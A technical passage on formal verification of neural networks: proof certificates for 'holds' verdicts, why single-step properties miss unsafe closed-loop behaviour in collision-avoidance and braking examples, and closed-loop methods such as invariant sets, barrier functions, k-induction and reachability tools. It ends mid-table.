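Tests can reveal bugs in a verifier but cannot show that there are none. Verifiers are usually too complex to prove correct, as Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues explain in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025). A verifier can instead produce a proof of each "holds" verdict for a much simpler program to check. If a bug or rounding error makes the verdict wrong, the proof should fail the check.

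*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) introduced this approach for verifiers that combine linear programming with case splits. The proof follows the tree of cases from the verifier's search. At the end of each branch it gives a Farkas certificate, a list of multipliers with which the branch's linear constraints add up to a contradiction. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever the constraints have no solution.

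We can write such a proof for the small network with the unsafe set y ≥ 2.5. Let r1 and r2 be the outputs of the two ReLUs, so y = r1 + r2. In the branch where the first neuron is inactive, the certificate is:

| Constraint | Reason | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| r1 ≤ 0 | first neuron inactive | 1 |
| r2 − 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 ≤ 1 | upper line for the second neuron | 1 |
| x1 ≤ 1 | input region | 0.5 |
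| −x2 ≤ 1 | input region | 0.5 |
| −r1 − r2 ≤ −2.5 | unsafe set | 1 |

If we multiply each row by its multiplier and add the rows, all the variables cancel on the left, and the right side is 0 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 − 2.5 = −0.5. The result is 0 ≤ −0.5, which is false, so this branch contains no counterexample. If the first neuron is active and the second inactive, y = x1 + x2, and the input limits x1 ≤ 1 and x2 ≤ 1 with multipliers of 1 give the same contradiction. If both are active, y = 2·x1, and we use the limit x1 ≤ 1 with a multiplier of 2.

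The checker has to confirm that

- every constraint comes from the network, the property, a split on that branch or an earlier result with its own proof;
- no inequality has a negative multiplier;
- the variables cancel and leave a contradiction;
- every split covers both the active and the inactive case.

The upper line in the table is an example of an earlier result. It is valid because the second pre-activation lies between −2 and 2, and the proof must also derive these bounds from the input limits. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) calls such bounds lemmas.

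Checking a proof needs no search and no division, so it is simpler and numerically more stable than finding one. If a rounding error led the verifier to a false contradiction, the check fails at that branch and the user receives a warning.

The main drawback of proofs for "holds" verdicts is their size. A counterexample is a short proof that a property fails, but if every "holds" verdict also had a short proof, NP would equal coNP, which most researchers doubt. Katz and colleagues needed about 37,000 splits on average to prove property 1 of the ACAS Xu networks. If each final case needs one 8-byte multiplier for each of the 300 neurons, such a proof takes very roughly 90 megabytes. α,β-CROWN needed 1.1 billion subproblems for the quadrotor proof, which would fill about a terabyte even at one kilobyte per subproblem. One way to save space is to look for shorter proofs, since there are often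 several ways to prove the same contradiction.

The checker can have bugs too. Marabou includes its own checker, and researchers have written another in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, so that they can prove the checker correct. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) describes modes that balance reliability against speed. A user can choose verified but slower data structures, or accept some parts of a proof without checking them to save time.

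According to *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024), the query consists of linear equations, bounds on the variables and a list of activation constraints. We still have to trust the software that translates the network and property files into this form. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic, so it does not cover departures from exact arithmetic in the deployed program.

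Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, who also work on NeuralSAT, address the same problem in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (2025). Ladner and colleagues cite this growing body of research when they say that a long-term goal for the competition is to require a proof for every "holds" verdict.

### What to check before relying on a "holds"

- Make sure that the verified network file is the one in use, and that the property's units match the network's preprocessing.
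- Find out which tool, version and mode produced the verdict, since not every mode gives a proof.
- Run an attack on the deployed program itself, on the hardware it will use.
- Give the verifier a similar property that you know to be false. With the small network, a tool that answers "holds" for the unsafe set y ≥ 1.9 has a bug. The test network should contain the same types of layers as the real one.
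- Repeat the proof with a verifier that does not use the same library to compute its bounds.
- Ask for the proved margin, and compare it with the differences between the deployed program's outputs and those of a 64-bit version. If the margin is not many times larger, the proof may not apply to the program.
- If the weights come from a source you do not trust, such a comparison on sample inputs is not enough. You need a guarantee that includes rounding.
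- For a small network whose failure would be serious, ask for a proof file and run a separate checker on it.

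## Why a verified network can still make unsafe sequences of decisions

A correct "holds" verdict covers one output for each input in the region. But a controller runs repeatedly, and each output changes the inputs that follow. In *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies*, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2023) note that most work on verifying networks deals with single calls, such as classifying an image, and ignores sequences of decisions.

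Let x be the state of the controlled system, u(x) the network's output and g the rule that gives the next state:

x′ = g(x, u(x)).

An open-loop property restricts the network's output u(x) for each x in a region. Safety depends on the whole sequence of states, and therefore also on the system dynamics g. Complete verifiers exist for open-loop properties of ReLU networks, but *ReachNN* (2019) points out that no algorithm can decide in general which states a network-controlled system will reach.

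An open-loop proof can fail to rule out unsafe sequences of decisions because the property is too weak, because proofs about single steps don't combine into a proof about the whole sequence, because the system leaves the verified region, or because the property omits something that affects the outcome.

### A property can hold while the car crashes

Suppose we prove that a network brakes whenever an obstacle is within 5 metres. A car travelling at 20 m/s that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. If it starts braking 5 metres away, it hits the obstacle at 18.7 m/s, even though the network satisfied the property at every step. A safe threshold would have to grow with the square of the speed and include the distance the car covers before its next decision. An open-loop verifier cannot detect this mistake because the car's braking strength is not part of the network.

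Property 3 of the ACAS Xu networks has a similar weakness. It forbids "clear of conflict" when an intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft. At the speeds in that region, they approach each other at about 1,940 feet per second or more, so they meet in less than a second. A strong turn moves the aircraft only about 20 feet sideways in that time. A near midair collision means coming within 500 feet horizontally without vertical separation, so no advisory can prevent one if both aircraft are at the same altitude. The property also allows any turn, so a network can satisfy it by alternating between strong left and strong right every second, which keeps the aircraft flying almost straight ahead.

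One remedy is to derive the property from the physics. *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2019) does this for VerticalCAS, a simplified system that tells pilots to climb or descend. The paper calls an advisory safeable if the aircraft can still avoid the intruder by switching to a strong climb or descent one second later. If the network always gives a safeable advisory when there is one, no encounter that starts in a safeable state ends in a near collision.

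Reluplex found counterexamples in 3,957 of 42,032 queries, and in two thirds of them the network's output was "clear of conflict". Many counterexamples lay on the boundary between two advisories, where the property required the network to switch at one exact point, which no trained approximation can do everywhere. A property strong enough to guarantee the outcome may therefore be too strict for any real network to satisfy.

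### Losing the link between state and action

To cover several steps, we could chain open-loop results together by bounding the network's output, adding it to the state and using the result as the next input region. This can fail even for a very well-behaved controller. Take a system whose state is a single number, with x′ = x + u(x) and the network

u(x) = −0.5·ReLU(x) + 0.5·ReLU(−x).

The network computes −0.5x, which is added to the state x, so the state halves at every step. If x starts in [−1, 1], the exact output range is [−0.5, 0.5]. Adding the two ranges gives [−1.5, 1.5] as the bound on the next state, and every further step multiplies the bound by 1.5.

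| Steps | Bound from adding ranges | Largest state actually possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 7.59 | 0.031 |
| 10 | 57.7 | 0.00098 |

The bound of 1.5 combines the state 1 with the output 0.5, which the network gives only at the state −1. This is a loss of dependency, in which the calculation treats the state and the output as independent although the state determines the output. A more precise output range would not help, because the range is already exact.

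A looser bound that keeps the link does much better. Linear bound propagation with slopes of 0.5 gives

−0.5x − 0.25 ≤ u(x) ≤ −0.5x + 0.25.

On their own, these lines allow outputs from −0.75 to 0.75. But adding x to them gives 0.5x ± 0.25, so the next state lies in [−0.75, 0.75]. The bound now shrinks by a quarter per step and reaches 0.056 after ten steps.

*Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* (2023) describes a case in which bounding the controller and the system separately fails to show that the loop is stable. *POLAR-Express* (2023) attributes one method's poor performance mainly to ignoring how the controller and the system interact. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (2023) describes preserving the dependencies at every step as a key challenge for this kind of analysis.

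The wrapping effect is a related loss that occurs when a method encloses the set of possible states in a simpler shape and then carries the extra states in that shape forward as if they were real. Suppose a system rotates its two state variables by 45 degrees around the origin at every step, and we enclose the result in an upright square each time. Each new square has to be √2 times as wide as the last. After eight steps, the true set is back where it started, but the enclosure is 16 times as wide.

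Both losses affect the proof and leave the system itself unchanged.

### Leaving the verified region

Suppose we have proved only that a network's output stays between −0.5 and 0.5 for every state x in [−1, 1]. Such a network could output 0.5 at x = 0.8. The next state would then be 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3, which the proof doesn't cover. To cover later steps, we would also have to show that a system starting in [−1, 1] never leaves it, which would make the interval an invariant set.

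The region of property 3 is only 300 feet deep. With one decision per second, the distance between the aircraft shrinks by about 1,940 feet from one decision to the next. The network therefore makes a decision inside the region in only about one in six such head-on encounters.

Violations can also lie where the system rarely goes. In *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, Genin, Papusha and colleagues trained a small network on a simplified collision-avoidance game. A state in this game is critical if the next action decides whether the aircraft can still be sure of avoiding the intruder. The researchers divided the critical states into 185,000 cells and proved only 21,400 safe. More than 90 percent of the rest contained a counterexample, but only 9.9 percent of randomly sampled encounters reached a critical cell. The share of a region that violates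 a property is thus a poor estimate of how often the system fails, although an intruder that deliberately steers towards those cells could reach them more often.

### What the property leaves out

An open-loop property does not account for a slow pilot, a gust of wind or another aircraft's manoeuvres. Delay alone can make a good controller unstable. In the halving example, suppose each output takes effect three steps late, so that x′ is the current state plus the output for the state three steps earlier. If the state has been 1 for some time when the controller starts, it swings to −1.25, then to 1.5, then to about −1.78, and the swings keep growing. The delay does not change the network, so every open-loop proof about it remains valid.

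Sensor errors make the state the network reads differ from the real one. A proof can allow for this by covering all states close to the measured one, but it must assume a limit on how large the errors can be. Random disturbances add a further difficulty, because a method that checks only whether a collision is possible rejects a system even when the chance of one is tiny. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) therefore computes upper bounds on the probability of a collision.

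### Closed-loop proofs under narrow assumptions

Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) introduced a way to include some of these factors in *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*. They divide the states into small cells and use an open-loop verifier to find every advisory the network can give in each cell. They then assume that any of these advisories can occur anywhere in the cell, and compute which cells the aircraft can reach one second later. They repeat this computation until the aircraft can reach a near collision or the set of reachable cells stops changing. The method still ignores which states within a cell produce which advisory, but small cells limit the resulting error.

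In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) applied the method to VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS, which advises turns and is a simplified relative of ACAS Xu. They built these systems because some of the real systems were not public. For VerticalCAS, they assumed that the intruder flies level. In the main analysis of HorizontalCAS, they fixed the aircraft's speed at 200 feet per second and the intruder's at 185.

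| System | Assumption | Proved safe? |
|---|---|---|
| VerticalCAS | acceleration within 5 ft/s² of the expected value | yes |
| VerticalCAS | acceleration within 6 ft/s² | no |
| VerticalCAS | pilot reacts up to three seconds late | no |
| VerticalCAS, no repeated reversals | pilot reacts up to three seconds late | yes |
| HorizontalCAS | aircraft turns exactly as expected | yes |
| HorizontalCAS | position errors of up to 5 percent | no |
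| HorizontalCAS | intruder as fast as the aircraft | no |

The pilot's delay creates a cycle. If the aircraft is just below the intruder, the network advises a descent, but the pilot is still following an older instruction to climb. Once the aircraft is above the intruder, the network changes its advice to "climb", just as the pilot starts the descent advised earlier. This can repeat until the two aircraft nearly collide, even though each advisory is sensible for their positions at the time.

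A "no" in the table may only mean that the method is too loose. For example, Julian and Kochenderfer's first paper included a standard test problem in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. They proved that the car always reaches the top for disturbances up to 0.25, but simulations with worst-case disturbances suggested that it still does for disturbances up to almost 0.5.

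### Collisions with the ACAS Xu prototype networks

The authors of *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran, analysed all 45 ACAS Xu networks. They covered the full range of speeds and made assumptions that favour the system:

- The intruder flies straight at constant speed.
- The aircraft also keeps a constant speed and follows each advisory exactly and at once.
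- The sensors are perfect.
- Every encounter begins with the intruder more than 60,760 feet away, outside the system's range.

They worked backwards from near collisions. This kind of search usually needs an enclosure of the network at each step, and Rober, Everett and colleagues (2022) show in *A Hybrid Partitioning Strategy for Backward Reachability of Neural Feedback Loops* how looseness in one step carries over to the next. Bak and Tran avoided enclosures by quantising the state, which means rounding positions, speeds and headings to a grid before the network reads them. The network then has a finite number of possible inputs, and simply running it on them gives exact answers. The search works as follows:

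1. Take a small set of near-collision states and one possible last advisory.
2. Compute exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier under that advisory.
3. Run the networks on the rounded versions of those earlier states, and keep only the states in which a network really gives the advisory.
4. Repeat from step 2 until no states remain or the search reaches a state outside the system's range.

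If no states remain for any starting set, the quantised system is safe. If the search gets back to a valid starting state, Bak and Tran run the original networks from there without rounding. If that run is safe, they make the grid finer and search again.

An initial grid of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees gave 1,267,200 starting sets. The search usually took less than a minute to find a near collision that also occurred with the original networks. The table shows four of these cases, with speeds in feet per second.

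| Aircraft's speed | Intruder's speed | Duration | Final distance | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1,113 | 58 s | 309 ft | the aircraft turned as soon as the intruder was in range, but was too slow |
| 114 | 1,100 | 61 s | 254 ft | the network steered the aircraft back into the intruder's path |
| 964 | 1,198 | 75 s | 498.5 ft | the network kept advising right turns until the end |
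| 111 | 390 | 159 s | under 500 ft | the advice switched from weak left to strong right shortly before the end |

The second case is the most troubling because, calculating from the starting positions and speeds, the intruder would have passed about 4,300 feet away if the aircraft had flown straight. The third case is marginal, only 1.5 feet inside the limit. In the last case, the switch occurred when the direction to the intruder jumped from −180 to 180 degrees. These are the same direction but very different inputs to the network, which Bak and Tran consider the likely cause.

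None of these encounters contradicts the proof of property 3. The property applies only when the aircraft flies at 980 feet per second or more, and it was slower in all four.

Random testing rarely finds such cases. Bak and Tran simulated 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters with both aircraft at the same altitude, which averaged 17 near collisions per batch. Another 100 batches, in which the aircraft were losing vertical separation, averaged only 0.07. The aircraft flew no faster than 453 feet per second in any of these near collisions, so the simulations found nothing like the third case.

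Bak and Tran also proved the quantised system safe when the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes and used 3.7 million starting sets. It does not cover the original networks, which read the state without rounding.

These findings may not carry over to a system in service. The networks compress an early prototype of the lookup table, and a later version would need its own closed-loop analysis. The search did not test the table itself, so it does not show whether the compression introduced the errors. Developers could remove the jump at 180 degrees by encoding the angle differently, and a longer range might prevent the first case. The intruder was faster than the aircraft in all four cases. In three of them it flew at roughly the speed of sound or above, which is rare, but the fourth involved ordinary speeds. Designers of such systems aim to reduce the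 overall risk of collision rather than to prevent every collision, so a rare failure does not by itself show that the system does more harm than good.

### Why open-loop checks remain useful

Julian and Kochenderfer call properties like those of the ACAS Xu networks "only sanity checks". That seems fair, but these checks have revealed real faults, including the disagreement with the lookup table found by checking property 8.

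Checking better properties reveals more serious faults. Teuber and colleagues checked eight VerticalCAS networks against a property derived from a safety proof about the aircraft's motion. They considered only intruders in level flight and ignored "clear of conflict" advisories. Two networks passed and six failed. In one counterexample, the network changes a climb into a descent, and a near collision follows six seconds later.

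An open-loop counterexample also identifies a single decision to correct. When a simulated encounter ends badly after 159 seconds, any of the earlier advisories could be the cause. An open-loop proof assumes nothing about the aircraft or the pilot, so it stays valid when they change, whereas a closed-loop proof may have to be redone for a slower pilot.

Closed-loop methods often use open-loop verifiers. The HorizontalCAS analysis needed 14.8 billion queries to the verifier ReluVal, which took 227 hours of processor time for networks with only three inputs. Each answer has to be right, because one missing advisory can hide a path to a collision. In the hill-climbing problem, Julian and Kochenderfer replaced the verifier with 100 random samples in each of 341,523 cells, and the samples missed one action that the network could take.

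## Using open-loop verifiers to prove safety over time

An open-loop verifier can check any function that we can write as a network. If we combine the controller and the system it controls into one network that maps the current state to the next, the verifier can therefore check properties of the closed loop. Several methods do this, and they differ in what the user has to supply and in how much time a proof covers.

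| Method | What the user supplies | What a proof shows |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant set | a set of safe states | safety for all time |
| Lyapunov function | a function that should fall at every step | the system approaches a target |
| Unrolling | a number of steps T | safety for T steps |
| k-induction | a number k | safety for all time |
| Reachability | a starting set and a time limit | safety up to the limit |
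| Proof about the physics | a rule for which actions are safe | safety for all time |

### Invariant sets

Let x′ = g(x, u(x)) be the next state, and let S be a set of safe states. Suppose that

x in S implies g(x, u(x)) in S.

If every state in S leads to a state in S after one step, a system that starts in S stays there forever, so S is an invariant set. The condition involves only one step, so a single query can prove it, with S as the input region and everything outside S as the unsafe set.

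In the system x′ = x + u(x) from the previous section, the network computes −0.5x with two ReLUs. For any state in S = [−1, 1], linear bounds put the next state in [−0.75, 0.75]. This interval lies inside S, so a state that starts in S never leaves it. Repeating the step ten times brought the bound down to 0.056, so the same bounds also show that the state approaches zero.

Many verifiers expect a plain sequence of layers, but here the state has to bypass the network. *Automated Reachability Analysis of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Adaptive Polytopes* (2022) solves this for linear dynamics with the identity x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which lets the state travel through the ReLU layers unchanged. In the example, the whole loop becomes

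x′ = 0.5·ReLU(x) − 0.5·ReLU(−x).

Even interval arithmetic now gives the exact range, [−0.5, 0.5], because the state and controller terms combine before we compute any bounds. In a deeper network they combine only in the last layer, so the improvement is usually smaller.

The hard part is choosing S. The set of all safe states is rarely invariant. For example, a car one metre from a wall at 20 m/s has not crashed yet but is about to. A counterexample to the query is a state in S whose next state lies outside S. Such a counterexample may mean that the system is unsafe, or only that S was a poor choice.

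### Barrier and Lyapunov functions

A barrier function b describes S by its sign, with b(x) ≤ 0 inside S and b(x) > 0 outside. It has to satisfy three conditions:

- b(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state.
- b(x) > 0 for every unsafe state.
- b(x) ≤ 0 implies b(x′) ≤ 0.

For a car that brakes at 5 m/s², the stopping distance at speed v is v²/10. If d is the distance to an obstacle, we can use

b(d, v) = v²/10 − d.

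At 20 m/s and 50 metres from the obstacle, b is −10 and the car can still stop. If the car coasts for one second, d falls to 30 and b rises to 10, so it will hit the obstacle whatever it does next. Full braking leaves b unchanged, but a controller that coasts in this state breaks the third condition.

For more complicated systems, researchers often train b as a second neural network. Training only fits b to sample states, so we still have to prove the conditions. We can join the controller, the dynamics and two copies of b into one network that outputs b(x) and b(x′). For the third condition, the unsafe set is the set of outputs with b(x) ≤ 0 and b(x′) > 0. In the cersyve problems from the annual verification competition, verifiers check learned functions of this kind by determining whether the set S contains a state that breaks the safety constraint, and whether the system can leave S in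 one step.

A Lyapunov function V shows that the system approaches a target. It is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and shrinks by at least a fixed fraction κ at each step. In the example above, V(x) = |x| works with κ = 0.5. A verifier needs a bounded region B, so the property usually looks like this:

V(x) < ρ implies V(x′) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and x′ in B.

The condition that x′ is in B keeps the state from jumping outside B, where V has not been checked, so the states in B with V below ρ form an invariant set.

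The competition's LSNC-ReLU problems, named after Lyapunov-stable neural control, apply such conditions to the small quadrotor controller that only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck could prove anything about. Lyapunov conditions are hard to prove partly because both sides of the inequality are zero at the target. This leaves no margin there, so splitting the inputs may never finish. Excluding a small region around the target avoids this, but the proof then shows only that the system gets close to the target.

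Exhaustive proofs of such functions scale poorly with system size. *Formal verification of neural certificates done dynamically* (2025) describes a monitor that runs alongside the system and checks a ReLU barrier function only for states just ahead of the current one. This takes little computation and does not require access to the controller. But it gives a warning rather than a proof in advance, so the system needs a safe action to fall back on.

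### Unrolling several steps into one network

If we have no candidate for S, we can connect T copies of the controller and the dynamics so that each copy's output state is the next copy's input. This composite takes the starting state and outputs the states after one to T steps. The verifier can check whether any of these states is unsafe, but the proof covers only the first T steps.

*One-Shot Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Dynamical Systems* (Chen, Preciado and Fazlyab, 2022) compares unrolling the steps with working step by step, where the verifier encloses the possible states after each step and starts the next step from that enclosure. In the rotating system from the previous section, drawing a new square after each step made the enclosure 16 times too wide after eight steps. If we unroll the eight steps, the verifier multiplies the eight affine maps together and gets the identity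 map, so the enclosure is the original square.

Chen and colleagues proved that unrolling is never looser than the step-by-step approach for a broad class of methods, including integer programming, linear programming and backward linear bounds. Both approaches put the same constraints on each neuron, but the step-by-step approach also lets each step begin anywhere in the previous enclosure, even at points that no starting state leads to. It therefore allows everything the unrolled problem allows, and possibly more.

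The result doesn't hold for every method. Forward linear bounds, which carry linear functions from the input towards the output, were looser after unrolling when Chen and colleagues tried them on a network that imitates an oscillator. Unrolling also doesn't help when there is only one state variable, because an interval already describes its possible values fully. In the halving example, linear bounds give 0.5625 after two steps with or without unrolling.

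The composite is T times as large as one copy, and the time for an exact search can grow exponentially with T. If ten neurons are unstable in each copy, one step has at most 1,024 cases, and five steps have at most about 10¹⁵. A common compromise is to unroll a few steps, enclose the resulting states in a set, and continue from that set.

### k-induction

A proof for T steps says nothing about step T + 1. k-induction can extend it to all time with two queries:

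1. Starting from any allowed state, the first k states are safe.
2. Whenever k states in a row are safe, the next one is safe too.

For k = 1, the second query asks whether the set of all safe states is invariant, which usually fails. A larger k can help. Suppose a controller's command takes effect one step late, so that

x′ = y and y′ = 0.5x,

where y is the stored command, and the state is safe if |x| ≤ 1. From x = 1 and y = 5, the next x is 5, so the safe set is not invariant. But if two states in a row are safe, |x| and |y| are both at most 1 in the earlier one. Two steps after it, the first variable is 0.5x, which is at most 0.5 in size. If both variables start between −1 and 1, the first query holds as well, and the system is safe for ever.

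The second query can fail because of sequences that the real system never produces. Increasing k rules out some of them but adds more copies of the network.

The tool whiRL checks policies trained by reinforcement learning in this way, using Marabou as its verifier. One of its test cases is a policy that decides how fast a computer sends data over the internet, based on a short history of measurements. At each step a new measurement replaces the oldest one, so consecutive copies share most of their inputs. There is no exact equation for how the internet behaves, so the new measurement can take any value within set limits.

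whiRL can also check that something good eventually happens, for example that the policy raises its sending rate when the connection is idle. A counterexample is then a cycle, a sequence of steps that returns to its first state without the rate having risen, because the policy could repeat it for ever. The first version of whiRL only searched for violations up to a fixed number of steps. Version 2.0, from 2021, added k-induction.

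### Following the system in continuous time

Most controllers read the state at fixed intervals and hold their output constant in between. A collision can happen between two readings, so reachability tools enclose the system's entire motion. In each control period, they bound the network's output as a function of the state, enclose the solutions of the equations of motion, and use the enclosure at the end of the period as the starting set for the next period.

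A Taylor model is one way to store such an enclosure. It consists of a polynomial and an interval that covers the error. Suppose the controller from the halving example sets the speed of x and holds it for one second, so that x(t) = x0 + t·u(x0). With the linear bounds −0.5·x0 ± 0.25 on the network, we get

x(t) = (1 − 0.5t)·x0 ± 0.25t

for every t from 0 to 1. The formula covers all the moments between two readings. It also preserves the link between state and output, since x0 appears in both. If the motion is nonlinear, the polynomial approximates it and the interval has to absorb the difference.

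Sasaki and colleagues report how four tools performed on 12 benchmarks in the 2026 contest for closed-loop systems. CROWN-Reach combines Taylor models with linear bounds from the library behind α,β-CROWN. JuliaReach combines Taylor models with zonotopes. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, and immrax uses intervals and polytopes with CROWN.

| Benchmark | State variables | Time covered | Decisions | Result |
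|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car following another car | 6 | 5 s | 50 | all four tools proved it |
| Cart with a rotating weight | 4 | 5 or 20 s | 10 or 20 | three tools proved all three versions |
| Unicycle | 4 | 10 s | 50 | three tools proved it |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 1 s | 20 | three tools proved it |
| Double pendulum | 4 | 0.4 or 1 s | 20 | one controller safe, the other unsafe |
| Airplane | 12 | 2 s | 20 | violated |
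| Attitude of a rigid body | 6 | 3 s | 30 | three tools proved it |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s | 50 | CORA and CROWN-Reach proved it |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle | 4 | 6 s | 30 | CORA and CROWN-Reach proved both controllers |
| VerticalCAS | 3 and the last advisory | 10 s | 10 | depends on the descent rate |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | 40 | undecided |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | 10 s | 500 | undecided |

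For VerticalCAS, the tools covered only pilots who always choose either the middle acceleration or the one that brings the aircraft closer to the intruder. The aircraft avoids a near collision if it starts out descending at 19.5 feet per second, but not at 25.5 or more. At 22.5, the outcome depends on the pilot's choice.

The docking benchmark sets a speed limit that depends on the spacecraft's distance from the target. Sasaki and colleagues blame this nonlinear limit for the lack of a proof. The margin is also very small. In the worst starting state the speed is 0.396 and the limit is 0.403, so an enclosure that is 2 percent too wide fails. JuliaReach did find a proof for a range of starting velocities half as wide.

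CORA solved the balancing task only after shrinking the starting set to 40 percent of its width in each of the four dimensions, or less than 3 percent of its volume. Small errors can build up over the task's 500 decisions, one every 0.02 seconds.

How a controller was trained can matter more than the choice of tool. CORA took 412 seconds to prove that the robot avoids the obstacle with an ordinary controller, and 2 seconds with a controller trained to cope with uncertain states. All the networks have at most about a thousand neurons, far fewer than open-loop verifiers can handle.

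### Discrete time and splits at later steps

Some verifiers replace the equations of motion with fixed time steps. The simplest rule, Euler's method, assumes that the rate of change stays constant during each step. We can then unroll the loop into an ordinary function, but that function may not behave like the original system.

Three properties hold in the contest's continuous-time models but fail in the Euler versions that *Closing the Loop* uses. Two concern the cart with a rotating weight. The cart is attached to a spring and moves without friction, so if left alone it swings back and forth with constant amplitude. Euler's method with 0.5-second steps multiplies the amplitude by √1.25 at each step, so it triples in ten steps. The third property concerns the single pendulum, which also violates it if the controller acts continuously, as immrax assumes. A proof therefore applies only to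 the model of time that the verifier used.

OVERT, an early method for discrete-time systems, encloses each nonlinear function in the dynamics, such as a sine, between two piecewise-linear functions. Its verifier, OVERTVerify, then passes all the time steps together to an integer-programming solver. This preserves the connections between steps, but it works only for controllers with ReLU activations and becomes slow for large networks.

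CLIPPER, the verifier in *Closing the Loop*, uses branch and bound with linear bounds instead. It first encloses the states in boxes, one step at a time. If that fails, it traces linear bounds back through several steps at once. It can also split the problem at a later time step, for example by halving the possible range of a car's speed at step 15. Every trajectory passes through one of the halves, so proving both halves safe proves all trajectories safe. Each half also gives tighter bounds on the motion from that step onwards. An ordinary input split is a split at step 0.

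Allowing splits at later steps reduced the volume of the final set by a factor of 1.4 on the unicycle benchmark and 1.7 on the attitude benchmark, compared with splitting only the starting set into the same number of pieces (96). The runs with later splits took 15 to 25 percent longer.

The tests used 12 problems from the 2025 contest. Four of the properties do not hold in discrete time, and for those a tool only had to compute the reachable set.

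| Tool | Problems handled (of 12) | Time on the unicycle |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPPER | 10 | 79 s |
| CORA | 8 | 13 s |
| immrax | 7 | no result |
| CROWN-Reach | 4 | no result |
| OVERTVerify | 4 | 16,348 s |

CLIPPER proved six of the eight properties that hold. None of the tools proved the other two, which concern the quadrotor and the docking spacecraft. But CORA had proved the quadrotor safe in continuous time in 33 seconds, so the failure on the quadrotor may come from the discrete-time version or the settings rather than from the task itself.

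CORA was faster than CLIPPER on the unicycle and on the robot that avoids an obstacle, probably because their motion rotates the set of states, and CLIPPER's boxes enclose a rotated set loosely. CLIPPER can split on neurons but never did in these tests. On the unicycle, only 7 of the network's 500 neurons were unstable in the first pass. Most of the looseness came from the dynamics, so a better open-loop verifier alone would not have helped much.

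### Deriving the network's property from the physics

Differential dynamic logic is a formal language for proofs about systems that combine decisions with continuous motion. Its proofs can establish safety for all time, even if the equations of motion have no closed-form solution. But its proof methods do not scale to neural networks. Teuber and colleagues therefore start with a control envelope, a rule that says which actions are allowed in each state without choosing between them. Someone first proves in the logic that every controller that follows the envelope is safe. The open-loop verifier then only has to prove that the network always chooses an allowed action.

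We can derive such a property for the car that brakes at 5 m/s². Suppose the network chooses once per second between full braking and coasting. The car can still stop if d ≥ v²/10, and full braking preserves this condition. Coasting uses up v metres in one second, so it is safe only if d ≥ v²/10 + v. The network therefore has to satisfy

v²/10 ≤ d < v²/10 + v implies full braking.

At 20 m/s, the car must brake whenever the obstacle is between 40 and 60 metres away. Below 40 metres there is no requirement, because a car that starts with enough room never gets that close at this speed. Above 60 metres both actions are allowed. A trained network can realistically satisfy this property because it can start braking anywhere beyond 60 metres, rather than at one exact point.

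Teuber and colleagues proved that if the network satisfies the derived property, the safety proof for the envelope also applies to the network. The resulting guarantee has no time limit and covers the motion between decisions. It depends on the assumptions about the physics, so it no longer holds if the road is icy and the car brakes at only 3 m/s².

The derived property usually contains terms such as v², which most open-loop verifiers cannot accept. The Mosaic method encloses these terms between straight lines. For example, between 10 and 20 m/s, v²/10 lies between 3v − 22.5 and 3v − 20. The verifier can then check a slightly larger region with straight edges, and a proof for that region also holds for the real one. A counterexample may lie outside the real region, so Mosaic checks it against the exact formula. The network is affine within one activation pattern, so this check involves only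 the network's few inputs and none of its neurons.

Teuber and colleagues applied the method to VerticalCAS networks with 270 ReLU neurons. The property combines up to 112 separate conditions. Rewriting it naively could have produced 39 trillion queries, but Mosaic needed about 19,000 because it groups them by input region. The proofs for the two networks that passed took about 20 minutes each. One proof needed the exact check because the straight-line version had produced spurious counterexamples. For each of the six networks that failed, the tool took between 3.7 and 5.5 hours to list every violating region. Developers can use this list to retrain a network or decide when a backup controller should take over.

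The main obstacle to wider use is the proof about the physics. Someone has to find an envelope for each new system and prove it safe before running the network verifier. Earlier researchers had already published such a proof for aircraft collision avoidance.

### Controllers that read camera images

All these methods need a function from the state to the network's input. If the input is a camera image, there is no equation for that function, so researchers put a trained image generator, or renderer, in front of the controller, as they did for the taxiing aircraft.

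In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) trained renderers whose extra inputs represent physical conditions such as lighting, so a box of these inputs covers a known range of conditions. Earlier image generators used random noise as the extra inputs, so nobody could say which conditions a box of them covered.

Their main test is a car that has to stop before it reaches an obstacle. One network estimates the distance from a 32-by-32-pixel image, and a second network sets the brakes, 20 times per second. They divided the starting distances (up to 60 metres) and speeds (up to 30 m/s) into 10,000 cells. The table compares their results with those of an earlier method by Cai, Fan and Bak.

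| Renderer | Method | Proved safe | Crash found | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
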